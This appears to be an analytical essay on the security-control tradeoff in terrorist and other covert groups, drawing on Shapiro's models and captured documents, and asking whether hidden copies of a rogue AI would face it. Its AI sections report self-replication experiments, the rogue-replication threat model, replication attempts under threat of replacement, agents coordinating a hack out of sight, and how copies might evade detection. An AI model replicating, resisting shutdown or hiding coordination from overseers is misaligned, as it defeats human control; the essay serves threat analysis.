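# Security versus control in covert organizations, and whether hidden copies of a rogue AI would face the same tradeoff

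## The tradeoff, and why it is asked about AI copies

A covert organization is a group that must stay hidden from a stronger opponent to survive. Terrorist groups are the best-studied kind, and underground parties and wartime resistance movements are other examples. Leaders of such groups face what political scientists call the security-control tradeoff. To control members, leaders have to send instructions, check what members have done and punish disobedience, and each of these can reveal the group to its opponent.

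In 2005, for example, senior leaders of al-Qa'ida in Iraq wrote to a cell in Ramadi that was killing too freely. They told the cell to spare everyone except spies, soldiers and police, since otherwise the population would start fighting the group in the streets, and they ordered the recipient to meet in person two days later. Not writing would have been safer, but the cell would presumably have gone on as before. The letter recorded a dispute and an upcoming meeting, and the United States captured it. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro 2008) quotes the letter from the Harmony database, the US Defense Department's collection of captured documents.

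Here, a leader sets the group's aims and an operative acts for the group, for example by planting a bomb or moving money. Control is how far operatives do what leaders want, when they want it. A security cost is the added risk of discovery from communicating, monitoring or punishing. A cell is a small unit that knows little about the rest of the group, so its capture exposes few others. But leaders may also know little about a cell, including what it is doing.

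This matters mainly because operatives left to themselves often don't do what their leaders would have chosen, a gap called preference divergence. Disloyalty and greed account for some of it. Shapiro distinguishes between underlying preferences, which are what a person ultimately wants, and induced preferences, which are what he wants to do given what he knows and how he interprets it. Members of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Indonesia, disagreed over both. In 2004 the head of a breakaway faction asked a mid-level commander for men, money and explosives to fight America and its allies anywhere, and the commander refused because he had a different understanding of jihad. In 1999 the group's leader had ordered a regional command to send fighters to the island of Ambon, but its members held back for months. They had the same information as he did, but they saw the violence there as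 a political quarrel between locals and migrants, while he saw it as a religious war.

Differences in information can do the same damage. During the Islamist revolt in Syria from 1979 to 1982, local cells repeatedly carried out attacks that leaders abroad opposed because they knew more about the wider political situation. Shapiro concludes, with the help of a formal model, that a group may face the tradeoff even when leaders and operatives want exactly the same thing. This part of his argument bears most directly on AI.

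### Delegation in firms and in covert groups

Ordinary firms have delegation problems too. An owner cannot watch every employee, and results depend partly on luck, so a lazy or dishonest employee can sometimes blame bad luck. Economists call this moral hazard. Shapiro, in *Terrorist Organizations’ Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, lists the usual remedies: firms audit their staff, offer wage schemes that attract only people whose interests match the firm's, and tie pay to performance. A firm can also keep proper accounts, take a thief to court, and dismiss a bad employee without much fear of what he will do next.

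A covert group cannot go to court, and open records are a danger to it. Auditing requires paperwork and extra messages. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) recounts how French police seized a large cache of documents belonging to Euskadi Ta Askatasuna (ETA), the Basque separatist group, at a chair factory in November 1986. French and Spanish police used the documents for a series of damaging raids. The following year, French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

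Withholding payment until an attack succeeds also works badly, because the people who arrange attacks rarely have the money to fund them in advance. Shapiro and Siegel reported in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* (2007) that they could not find any case of this.

Punishment carries the most obvious risk, because a dismissed or frightened member can inform. Jamal al-Fadl fled after he was caught stealing money from al-Qa'ida. He approached the US government to save himself and his family, and later testified in the trial over the bombing of the American embassies in East Africa. In 1999, al-Qa'ida's second-in-command rebuked a member of a Yemeni cell over his accounts, and the man quit the network. Groups with a strong local presence, such as the IRA, can threaten to kill people who misbehave, but even this may be expensive. Shapiro and Siegel cite a study of Palestinian groups in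 Lebanon between 1976 and 1983, which found that those that punished disloyalty had to pay higher wages.

Leaders can also encourage members to form relationships that give them more to lose if they are caught stealing, but every extra tie lets one arrest expose more people. Or they can accept the waste and send enough money that the operatives still get what they need after everyone along the way has taken a cut.

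These difficulties seem to be common. Shapiro and Siegel read ninety memoirs by members of terrorist groups, from the 1880s on, and found nontrivial delegation problems in fifty-seven. Twenty-five described monitoring that left records the authorities could have used against the group. Memoir writers are not a representative sample, but Shapiro and Siegel argue that they probably underreport such problems, because most look back fondly on their groups and office routine is dull to read about.

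### Where the idea came from

Revolutionaries complained about the problem long before academics modelled it. Shapiro and Siegel name a 1993 article by Chai as one of the first formal analyses of what goes on inside terrorist groups. Chai asked why anyone joins a covert anti-government organization when the chance of personal gain is so small, and his answer helps explain why several European groups made recruits commit a violent act before admitting them. Shapiro and Siegel studied what happens after people join, when members handle money that their leaders cannot trace.

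*The terrorist's dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) gives the fullest statement of the tradeoff. It gave the tradeoff its popular name and followed it through groups on four continents since the 1880s. The dilemma is more severe when the opponent is looking harder, whereas a group with a safe haven can hold meetings and keep files. McGahan's review of the book (2015, *Book Review*) notes that Shapiro treats al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan before the attacks of September 2001 as an exception, because it had a security that terrorist groups can no longer count on.

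### What a copy is

The AI models behind current chatbots and AI agents consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. A copy is one running instance of a model, started by loading the weights onto suitable hardware. Thousands of copies can run from the same weights at once, and they share whatever abilities and inclinations the model acquired in training.

The copies do not share context or memory. A copy's context is its instructions and the text it has read and written so far, and its memory is whatever notes it keeps between sessions. A copy that has spent an hour reading a company's e-mail has information that a copy on another machine lacks. The second copy can get that information only if one sends the other a message or both can open the same file.

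To set up a new copy elsewhere, an AI agent has to move more than the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment. The application code includes the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps.

A rogue AI is an AI system that is outside the control of its developers and users and pursues aims they did not authorize. In 2024 METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. If such a system copied itself onto many rented or hijacked computers, each copy would need to hide from the machine's owner, and all of them would need to hide from governments and the company that trained the model. Together,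 the copies would meet the definition of a covert organization.

### How close such a population is

The evidence on whether AI systems can replicate has changed quickly. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven leading models on RepliBench, which measures the skills that replication requires. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks, but models failed completely at the identity checks that financial firms require.

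A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave an AI agent one prompt, telling it to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, succeeded in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%.

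In a single run, they also started Qwen3.6-27B in Canada and let it continue on its own. It reached three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At each step the model passed on its weights, its harness and the original prompt, so each new copy received the same instruction, but not necessarily everything its predecessor had learned along the way.

In a separate set of runs with a larger Qwen model, the biggest drop in success came when one AI agent had to delegate to another. The first agent took full control of the target in 64% of runs and was then supposed to hand the copying to a second agent, which located the model files in only 26%. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to overfull context and slow transfers, and nothing suggests that the second agent had a different goal.

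The targets in these experiments were easy. Each had one planted weakness and no defensive layers, the prompt named the server to attack, and the server had the expensive processors a model needs. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, addressed part of that obstacle in October 2026 by studying whether models of 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers in the weights) could run on hijacked household devices instead. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that such models could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, and that they replicated across a simplified test network. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*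 reports that the tests used 15 cheap Android TV boxes and that the company expects such a population might take days to double. Anthropic also suggested that small models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. His scepticism seems fair about an immediate crisis, but it is a weaker objection to the trend in the Palisade figures.

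Being able to replicate is different from trying to. Air and colleagues told their models to replicate. They note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have provoked attempts under special conditions, for instance by telling a model it was about to be replaced.

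No population of escaped copies is publicly known. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reported in October that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own confines, but that full escape remained hypothetical. The nearest thing to a covert organization of copies so far is a group of OpenAI's AI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

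### Two opposed claims

One claim is that hidden copies of an AI would act as one. The copies have the same weights, so they would want the same things and tend to reason alike, and none would need to recruit or pay strangers. Their opponents would be rival companies, governments that distrust each other, and thousands of owners of infected machines. On this view, the copies would have unity of command, meaning that all parts of a force act on one plan under one authority, and the defenders would lack it.

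The opposite claim is that hiding would divide the copies as it divides human groups. This extends Shapiro's point about information to machines, though he studied only people. Copies on different computers would see different things. Suppose one of them discovers that defenders have begun to watch for a certain kind of file transfer. Even with identical weights, it would have to either warn the others and risk that someone notices the warning, or keep quiet and let them go on exposing themselves.

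How much of the human dilemma carries over therefore depends on why preferences diverge in human groups. Copies of one model might escape most of the problem if covert groups lose control mainly because their members want different things. If the main cause is that members know different things, copies would escape it only to the extent that they could talk to each other more safely than people can. Air and colleagues give some reason to think they could. Large transfers of model files are routine in the AI industry, and a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But defenders can learn to look for those transfers, as well as for unusual processor use and network scanning.

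## Formal models of leaders, operatives and hidden networks

Researchers have modelled covert organizations in two ways. Some model one leader and one operative and work out when the leader can get what he wants. Others model the group as a network and work out which members should be in contact, or which should know enough to betray the others. The leader-operative models are more directly relevant to whether groups lose control because their members want different things or because they know different things.

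### A leader, an operative and two targets

*Models of Terrorist Organization* (Shapiro, 2013) sets out the mathematics behind *The terrorist's dilemma*. In its simplest model, a group carries out two attacks in sequence, each on one of two targets. The leader has worked out which target would serve the group best, and the operative has reached her own conclusion from her own information. Neither knows which target the other prefers, but both know how likely they are to disagree.

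In each round, the leader first decides whether to send an order that names a target. Sending an order reduces security because the government may intercept the courier. The operative then attacks whichever target she chooses. The leader sees her choice and decides whether to punish her.

Punishing an operative also puts the leader at risk, because she may retaliate. David Ervine, a former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that an admiral doesn't have to worry about a sailor coming off watch and shooting him. "My admiral did have that concern," he said.

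A punished operative also loses her job, and a new operative carries out the second attack. The replacement is more likely to agree with the leader. Shapiro reasons that the punishment shows potential recruits what the leader wants, so those who disagree stay away.

The model has eight quantities. The values on the right are for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | what the leader gains from an attack on the target he prefers | 10 |
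| t | what the operative gains from an attack on the target she prefers | 5 |
| r | what punishment costs the operative | 2 |
| s | what punishing her costs the leader | 2 |
| c | the security cost of sending an order | 1 |
| δ | how much the second round counts compared with the first, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| ρ | the chance that the first operative disagrees with the leader about the target | 0.3 |
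| ρ₂ | the chance that a replacement disagrees with him | 0.1 |

An attack on the other target is worth nothing to the person who opposed it. The weight δ reflects the danger that operatives face from the government whether or not the leader sends orders. δ is low in a dangerous place because an operative may not be around for a second attack.

### Three conditions for control

The model is easiest to solve from the end. After the second attack, the leader has no reason to punish anyone, because punishment would lower his payoff by s and no third attack follows. The operative knows this, so she chooses the target she prefers for the second attack. The leader expects this and gives no order, since an order would lower his payoff without changing her choice. He can therefore control only the first attack, and he can do so because the operative wants to take part in the second.

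For this to work, an operative who disagrees with an order must still prefer to obey it. If she obeys, she gets nothing now and δt later. If she disobeys, she gets t now, loses r and has no part in the second attack. She obeys if

r ≥ (1 − δ)t

In the example, obeying is worth 4 to her and disobeying is worth 3, so she obeys. Shapiro calls this the motivational constraint.

The leader must also want to punish an operative who disobeys and keep one who obeys, which is the credibility constraint. Disobedience tells him that she will choose the wrong target again, so keeping her is worth nothing. Replacing her is worth (1 − ρ₂)δb − s, or 5.2. Obedience tells him nothing about her views, because she would have obeyed either way. Keeping an obedient operative is worth (1 − ρ)δb, or 5.6, which is slightly better than replacing her. Shapiro combines the two requirements:

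ρ − ρ₂ ≤ s/(δb) < 1 − ρ₂

Here s/(δb) is 0.25, which lies between 0.2 and 0.9. If the leader lost only 1 by punishing, instead of 2, he would do better to dismiss even an obedient operative and take his chances with a new one. She would then have nothing to gain by obeying, so in this model a leader can lose control because punishing hurts him too little.

Finally, the order has to be worth its security cost. This is the security constraint:

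c ≤ ρ(s + b(1 − δ(1 − ρ₂)))

The order matters only if the leader and the operative disagree, which is why ρ multiplies everything else. When they do disagree, the order gets the leader the attack he wanted, worth b, and spares him the loss s from punishing her. But an operative who follows orders does not reveal what she would have done on her own, so he enters the second round without knowing whether he can rely on her. If he had given no order, he would have found out and could have replaced her with someone who probably agreed with him. That lost opportunity is worth δb(1 − ρ₂).

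In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3 × (2 + 10 × 0.28) = 1.44, so the leader sends an order only if doing so reduces security by at most 1.44.

### How control fails

At c = 1, all three conditions hold, and Shapiro calls the result high control. The leader sends an order and the operative follows it. He then keeps her on, and she attacks whatever she likes the second time.

Now suppose the government gets better at intercepting couriers and c rises to 2. The operative would still obey an order, but the leader no longer sends one, because his expected payoff over the two rounds would be 13.6 if he did and 14.16 if he keeps quiet. The operative attacks the target she prefers, which is the wrong one 30% of the time, and he dismisses her when it is. Shapiro calls this outcome "trust but punish."

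Suppose instead that c stays at 1 but δ falls to 0.5 because the government has become better at catching operatives generally. An order would now be worth 2.25 to the leader if the operative obeyed it, even more than before. But an operative who disagrees gets 3 by disobeying and only 2.5 by obeying, so she would disobey. The leader therefore sends no order, and the group ends up with trust but punish again.

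These two failures look the same from outside but need different remedies. A safer courier would restore control in the case where c rose to 2, but would not help where δ fell to 0.5. There the leader would need a punishment that reduced the operative's payoff by at least 2.5.

Control can also fail because the leader loses too much by punishing. Once s exceeds 7.2, he will not dismiss an operative even when he knows she prefers the wrong target. Because she does not fear dismissal, orders are pointless and she chooses the target both times. Shapiro calls this outcome "independent agents."

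| Case | Outcome | Chance that the first attack hits the leader's target | Chance that the second does |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | high control | 100% | 70% |
| c = 2 | trust but punish | 70% | 97% |
| δ = 0.5 | trust but punish | 70% | 97% |
| s = 8 | independent agents | 70% | 70% |

The second column of percentages follows from Shapiro's assumptions, though he does not calculate it. Under "trust but punish", the leader accepts a badly chosen first attack and learns from it what kind of operative he has. That would be reasonable for a group that can survive a mistake, but a poor choice for one whose first attack on the wrong target would turn the public against it. The model leaves out this effect.

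The percentages also depend on which equilibrium the leader and the operative reach. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone, and the same parameter values can support more than one. At c = 1, for instance, both high control and silence are equilibria. Silence holds if the operative would take any message as proof that the leader disagreed with her, because the leader then does better not to write. Shapiro finds beliefs like this unappealing, but he does not show that high control is the only sensible outcome, and he leaves out strategies in which either side acts at random. He therefore shows when a leader could keep control, but not that the leader would.

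### Orders by exception and no orders at all

The leader can sometimes do better by agreeing with the operative beforehand on what his silence will mean. In another version of the model, Shapiro supposes that one of the two targets is usually the right one. The operative attacks that target by default, and the leader sends an order only when he wants the other one. Shapiro calls this management by exception.

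This arrangement can survive a much higher security cost. A leader who wants the unusual target and says nothing is certain to get the wrong attack, and he also bears the loss from dismissing the operative. He will therefore send the order as long as c is no more than b + s, which is 12 with the values above. By comparison, ordinary high control in this version breaks down once c passes 1.92 if the operative prefers the usual target 70% of the time. The saving comes from an understanding the two sides reached before the danger began, and it lasts only while they agree on which target is the usual one.

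If messages are more dangerous still, the leader may never send any. He publishes general guidance, operatives attack the target he is more likely to want, and he does not replace them. Shapiro connects this to "leaderless resistance", a strategy that Louis Beam advocated in 1992. It works only if operatives do not care too much about their own preferences. Let p be the chance that the leader wants the usual target. An operative who prefers the unusual one will conform if t is below pr/(1 − δp). With p at 0.8 and the other values unchanged, the limit is about 4.4. The operative in the example, whose t is 5, would attack the target she prefers.

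Under this arrangement, the leader can easily punish an operative who disobeys by disowning him in public. But one time in five in this example, the leader wants the unusual target, and the group attacks the wrong one even though nobody has disobeyed.

### When both want the same thing

So far, control has failed because the leader and the operative prefer different targets. In his 2008 paper, Shapiro separates this problem from that of differing information. The targets in his model are points on a continuous line, and he says he prefers to think about terrorist organization using this model.

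The leader knows the ideal target, θ, but the operative knows only the range of possible targets and how likely each one is. If the leader sends a message, the chance that the attack succeeds falls from l to h, because the government may discover the plot. The group loses f if the attack fails. If the attack succeeds but misses the ideal target, the group loses β times the distance of the miss, so β measures how much precision matters.

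Suppose that the two want exactly the same thing. If the leader names the target, the operative attacks it, and if he says nothing she attacks the middle of the range, which is her best guess. He names it only if it lies further from the middle than

(l − h)f/(βl)

Suppose targets are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the chance of success is 80% without a message and 60% with one, f is 10, and β is 1. The formula then gives 2.5, so the leader sends a message when the ideal target is below 7.5 or above 12.5, and otherwise lets the operative attack 10.

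A quarter of the time, a perfectly loyal operative attacks the wrong place, and the rest of the time the group accepts a greater risk of failure. The average loss per attack is 3.75. It would be 2 if messages were safe, because the leader would always send one, and 6 if he never sent one. The security-control tradeoff therefore adds 1.75 to the average loss, even in a group whose members all agree.

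The size of that loss depends on how much danger a message adds. If h were as high as l, the leader would name every target and loyal members would face no tradeoff. If h fell from 60% to 40%, he would stay silent half the time. The loss also depends on how much a mistake matters to the leader. If he doubles the weight he puts on precision, the range in which he stays silent halves. Shapiro tested that prediction on documents from al-Qa'ida in Iraq.

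Disagreement makes matters worse. Suppose the leader's ideal target is θ, but the operative would rather attack a point a distance d below it. If the leader names θ honestly, the operative attacks θ − d. If he names θ + d to compensate, she learns to allow for that too. Exact messages therefore stop conveying information, but vague ones still can. In the simplest equilibrium of this kind, the leader can indicate only that the target is low or high, or say nothing.

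When d is 1 in the example, he says "low" for targets below about 0.8 and "high" for those above about 9.9, and he stays silent 45% of the time instead of 25%. Each message he sends still carries the full security risk but tells her much less. When they disagree less, he can divide the range more finely and send more precise messages.

In these models, the leader knows more than the operative about which targets will help the cause. Economists usually assume that the person doing the work is better informed. Shapiro defends his choice by arguing that life underground cuts operatives off from political news, and he notes that senior people in armies and other organizations also tend to know more than their juniors. But an operative may know things about her surroundings that the leader doesn't, and she would then have to tell the leader. The model has no message from operative to leader, so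 it cannot show what a group loses when such reports are too dangerous to send.

Shapiro finds that a government may increase communication within a group by making communication more dangerous. When only the vague messages are available, this happens if the range of possible targets is wider than 6f/β, which is 60 in the example. He suggests that this result helps explain why many groups centralize authority during a crackdown. But the result depends on the leader and operative disagreeing. When they want the same thing, making messages riskier always makes the leader send fewer of them.

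He also adds a second round to this model, with punishment between the two attacks. Leaders again do best when they can punish their operatives, but not too easily. He warns that a real group's record of punishments is a poor measure of how much its members disagree. A group that punishes nobody may have very obedient members, or quarrelsome ones who fear a threat the leader never needs to carry out.

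### Money and discipline

Shapiro and Siegel's 2007 model deals with people who want money, whereas operatives who prefer a different target may be sincere. Shapiro and Siegel had noticed that operatives were often short of funds even when their organizations seemed to have plenty. In the model, leaders pass money to operatives through middlemen they cannot watch closely, some of whom care about the cause and others about how much they can keep.

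Shapiro and Siegel point out, in a passage quoted by the political science site Good Authority, that a greedy middleman need only pass on enough money for an acceptable number of attacks to succeed. Suppose a leader sends 20 for an attack, which gives it an 80% chance of success, while 10 would give it a 60% chance. The leader can infer very little from one failure, since even a fully funded attack fails one time in five. If he would be satisfied with success a little more than half the time, the middleman can pass on 10 and keep 10.

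In his chapter on terrorist financing, Shapiro gives two reasons why middlemen may be especially likely to behave like this. People who last a long time in a terrorist network tend to be less committed and less willing to volunteer for the most dangerous missions. Handling money is also safer than carrying out attacks, so it tends to attract less committed people.

Leaders can tolerate some theft, but Shapiro and Siegel find that they stop funding attacks when middlemen are greedy enough and the group's budget is tight enough. A group may then fail to act even though it has the money, a workable plan and willing operatives, because the middlemen would take more than the leader will accept losing.

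Threats could help if the middleman believes them. Shapiro's 2013 paper likens its credibility constraint to a time-consistency problem in Shapiro and Siegel's 2012 article, which deals with discipline. Before sending money, a leader wants the middleman to believe that he will punish theft. Once the money is stolen, punishing the middleman will not recover it and may create an informer. The leader will punish theft only if he expects to gain enough later, and a middleman who can work that out will know when it is safe to steal.

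The model built on greed does little to explain a group whose members have no use for money. But moral hazard can arise without money, since members may also be lazy.

### Who should be in contact with whom

Models of one leader and one operative leave out how a larger group's members are connected. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), a discussion paper by Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, considers every network of a fixed number of members in which a message can get from anyone to anyone else. A good network should let information travel easily and lose few members when the authorities discover one of them. Lindelauf and his colleagues treat these aims as two parties bargaining with each other. They use a standard method from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which in its simplest form picks the option with the highest product of the two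 parties' scores.

A simplified calculation based on the same idea shows how this works in a group of six. In a star, one central member is in contact with the other five, who have no contact with each other. In a ring, each member is in contact with two neighbours. The score for information flow is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members. The score for secrecy is the share of the group that remains hidden after the police catch one member and, through him, everyone he is in contact with.

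| | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps between two members | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| Members still hidden, if the police are equally likely to catch anyone | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Combined score | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Members still hidden, if the risk is proportional to a member's contacts | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Combined score | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The star does better on both counts if everyone runs the same risk. The police usually catch someone at the edge, who can lead them only to the centre, and the other four members escape. But a person who deals with everybody is probably easier to find. If the risk rises in proportion to a member's contacts, the ring comes out ahead, because the police catch the star's central member half the time and through that member find everyone else.

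The third possibility is that everyone is in contact with everyone else. This is disastrous if one arrest exposes all of a member's contacts. But if the police have only a 20% chance of tracing each contact and are equally likely to catch anyone, the all-to-all network scores 0.67 and the star 0.47. In this small example, the two networks score the same when that chance is 50%.

Lindelauf and his colleagues find the same pattern for networks in general. When all members are equally exposed, the best network is either a star or an all-to-all network, depending on how likely the authorities are to detect a link. When exposure depends on a member's place in the flow of information, the best networks look like cells. A group can therefore have many links between members if its messages are hard to trace, and can use a central coordinator if he is no easier to find than anyone else.

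A follow-up paper, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009), found that networks balanced in this way keep working well when the authorities remove their best-connected members. It suggests this may explain why global terrorist networks have survived. The explanation holds only if real groups are structured like the ideal networks, which has to be determined by measurement.

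In these models, network members have no preferences, never lie and never refuse an order. In the published version, Lindelauf and colleagues describe the tradeoff as one between secrecy and operational efficiency. A network that scores well can deliver a leader's order quickly and with little risk, but the score does not measure whether anybody will follow the order.

### Who should be able to betray whom

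Trust between members often rests on what they know about each other. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) model this in *How to Organize Crime*. Each member has information that could ruin him, such as his identity, his whereabouts or evidence against him, and can give it to another member, who then has the power to punish him. But if the authorities catch the recipient, they also catch the person he knows about.

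Members have a reason to want this kind of hold over each other. In the 2006 version of the article, Baccara and Bar-Isaac suppose that members repeatedly choose whether to do burdensome work for the group. Each contribution benefits everyone, but the benefit to any one person is smaller than the burden on the contributor. Everyone would be better off if they all worked, but each would rather leave the work to the others. The threat of punishment can keep them working.

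A member needs to give this power to at most one other person. In the model, a second person who knows his secret cannot make the punishment worse, but gives the police another way to find him. Whom he should trust depends on who is likely to get caught, as an example with four members shows.

Suppose members A and B each have a 25% chance of detection, while C and D have a higher chance, which is equal for both. The group gains 1 for each member who puts himself in someone's power and loses 2 for each member whom the authorities detect. A and B should exchange information with each other, since they are the safest people to trust. C and D can either exchange information with each other or both confide in the safer pair.

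If C and D each have a 40% chance of detection, they should confide in each other. This adds an expected loss of 0.48 for each of them, compared with 0.525 for confiding in A or B, because A and B also know about each other and the arrest of either exposes everyone connected to them. At 70%, the losses are 0.42 and about 0.26, so C and D should confide in A or B instead. The better choice changes at 7/16, or just under 44%. People who are very likely to get caught make bad confidants, but they have little to lose by confiding in others because the police will probably find them anyway.

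The model can therefore produce both cells and hierarchies. When members face similar risks, they should form separate pairs or exchange no information. When the risks differ greatly, the one or two least exposed members should hold information on the most exposed.

The result changes if the authorities look for criminal activity instead of watching particular people. A member who does no illegal work is then safe, and the others can give him power over them at no extra risk. With four members, a hierarchy under an inactive head has a net value of 3, compared with 0.5 for two pairs in which everyone works. Baccara and Bar-Isaac think this fits the Mafia, whose leaders are supposed to enforce discipline without taking part in the crimes.

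They also work out how the authorities should divide a fixed surveillance budget. Watching everyone equally is sometimes best, because it can stop members exchanging information altogether. But sometimes it leads them to form pairs, which is an efficient arrangement. The authorities would then do better to ignore one member completely and watch the rest equally, because the group would reorganize around the ignored member and be less efficient than it was in pairs.

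This advice assumes that the group knows exactly whom the authorities are watching, which real conspirators rarely do. It also assumes that members settle on the arrangement that is best for all of them, which ignores much of the difficulty of running a secret group. The model also leaves out members who attack the wrong target for sincere reasons. Its members all value the same work and are tempted only to do less of it, so their hold over each other serves to keep them working. It would not help an operative who wanted to do the right thing but did not know what it was.

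Network models also assume that the need for secrecy shapes a group in a predictable way. The sociologist Nick Crossley notes that early academic work took this for granted, whereas studies of actual covert networks find a variety of structures, reflecting different ways of staying secret and very different conditions. That variety is evidence against any single best design. It is less of a problem for the models of Baccara and Bar-Isaac and of Lindelauf and his colleagues, in which the best design depends on how the authorities search. Testing these models would require knowing what risks each member faced at the time, which outsiders seldom know.

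## Captured documents and case histories

Most of what outsiders know about the inner workings of covert organizations comes from captured papers, memoirs and interviews. The largest collection of papers is the Harmony database. Shapiro reported in 2008 that it held more than a million documents from Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere, about a quarter of them fully translated. They range from strategy papers and accounts to letters between relatives. Only small selections have reached the public, many of them through the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point. The center's *Harmony and Disharmony* (2006) draws on 28 al-Qa'ida documents. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud, Caudill and colleagues, 2012) studies 17 letters and drafts that American forces took from Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan when they killed him in May 2011.

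Intelligence agencies choose which captured documents to release, and they do so after they have finished using them. Lahoud and colleagues at West Point had no say in which 17 documents they received, out of reportedly thousands of items in Bin Laden's house, and they acknowledge that they were judging the whole from a small part. They found the official English translation so poor in places that they corrected it or made their own, and some of the dates were wrong. The letters were computer files, so nobody can be sure that the ones Bin Laden wrote ever reached anyone.

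Capture also biases the evidence, because groups that write nothing down leave no documents to find. The archives therefore probably exaggerate how much paperwork covert groups do. The centre wrote *Harmony and Disharmony* to help the United States exploit divisions within al-Qa'ida, so it had a reason to look for such divisions. Shapiro wrote the report's theoretical chapter, so the report and his own papers are not independent of each other.

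Memoirs have different weaknesses. For his 2013 book, Shapiro used 108 memoirs by people from 40 groups, and again argued that they understate delegation problems. Marone (2014), in a review of the book, calls this use of memoirs innovative and promising. But in a memoir or an interview, a former leader may have a motive to exaggerate disobedience, since it lets him blame someone else for a massacre. Bin Laden's private letters are more convincing evidence of disobedience because he complained in them about his own allies, while in public he blamed the West and Muslim rulers.

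### Why operatives and leaders disagree

Shapiro gives three reasons why operatives tend to want different things than their leaders do: the selection of people who are good at violence, differences in information, and the effects of living underground.

People who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. Lenin complained repeatedly about this in his own party, the Russian Social Democrats, whose local cells carried out revenge attacks in the 1890s and 1900s that Marxist theory could not justify. Jemaah Islamiyah recruited career criminals to fill out its paramilitary units and got both excessive violence and ordinary crime. A group cannot easily avoid this by choosing gentler recruits, because it needs people who can fight.

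Leaders and operatives also learn different things about the political effects of what they do. This doesn't always make the operatives more aggressive. At one point, leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas in Amman authorized attacks while its political leaders in Gaza wanted to lie low. People who form a cell on their own may know even less about politics. In 2007, the alleged leader of a plot against John F. Kennedy airport in New York said an attack there would be like killing Kennedy twice, because Americans loved him.

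Isolation can change people after they join. Members of an underground cell have few outside contacts, risk arrest if they seek more, and become strongly attached to one another. They may come to value action for its own sake. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the Red Brigades in Italy spent more and more of their effort on attacks that appealed only to their own members and reduced their outside support.

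*Harmony and Disharmony* includes rivalry between groups, rather than differences in information, in its list of reasons why leaders and operatives disagree. Hamas began to promote terrorist attacks largely because it was competing with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, although the Muslim Brotherhood, the wider movement it came from, did not want them. Fatah, the main secular Palestinian group, later took up suicide attacks to keep Hamas from winning over the public. But such rivalry can push leaders as well as operatives into violence, so it is less clearly a reason for them to disagree.

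Isolation, like a difference in information, can create disagreement among people who held the same views when they joined. It could therefore do the same even among identical copies of an AI.

### Killing the wrong people

Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led a group of mostly foreign fighters in Iraq, pledged loyalty to Bin Laden in October 2004 after eight months of negotiations. His group then took the name al-Qa'ida in Iraq. Its campaign of beheadings that year had badly damaged the fighters' reputation among Sunni Iraqis. It also attacked Shiites, a policy Zarqawi had announced long before he joined al-Qa'ida.

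In June 2005, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Bin Laden's deputy, apparently wrote to Zarqawi criticizing the attacks on Shiites and arguing that some of the group's most violent acts might be doing political harm. He also conceded that the leadership in Afghanistan did "not know the full truth" about Iraq. American officials published the letter that October, and the Combating Terrorism Center describes it as "reportedly" Zawahiri's.

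That concession made Zawahiri's advice easy to dismiss, since Zarqawi could reply that he, unlike Zawahiri, was in Iraq. But better information would probably not have settled the dispute, because Zarqawi regarded Shiites as enemies on religious grounds.

In a lecture published on jihadist websites in October 2005, Zarqawi argued that scholars living in safety should not issue rulings about a war they were not fighting. The centre thinks he meant his former mentor, Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi, rather than Zawahiri, though his argument would apply to any distant superior. Later that year his group bombed hotels in Amman, and one bomb killed guests at a wedding, which turned many Jordanians against him. Zarqawi may have approved the target, but the centre thinks the bomber more likely chose the largest crowd without considering the consequences. If so, Zarqawi had trouble controlling his own operatives,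 just as Zawahiri had trouble controlling him.

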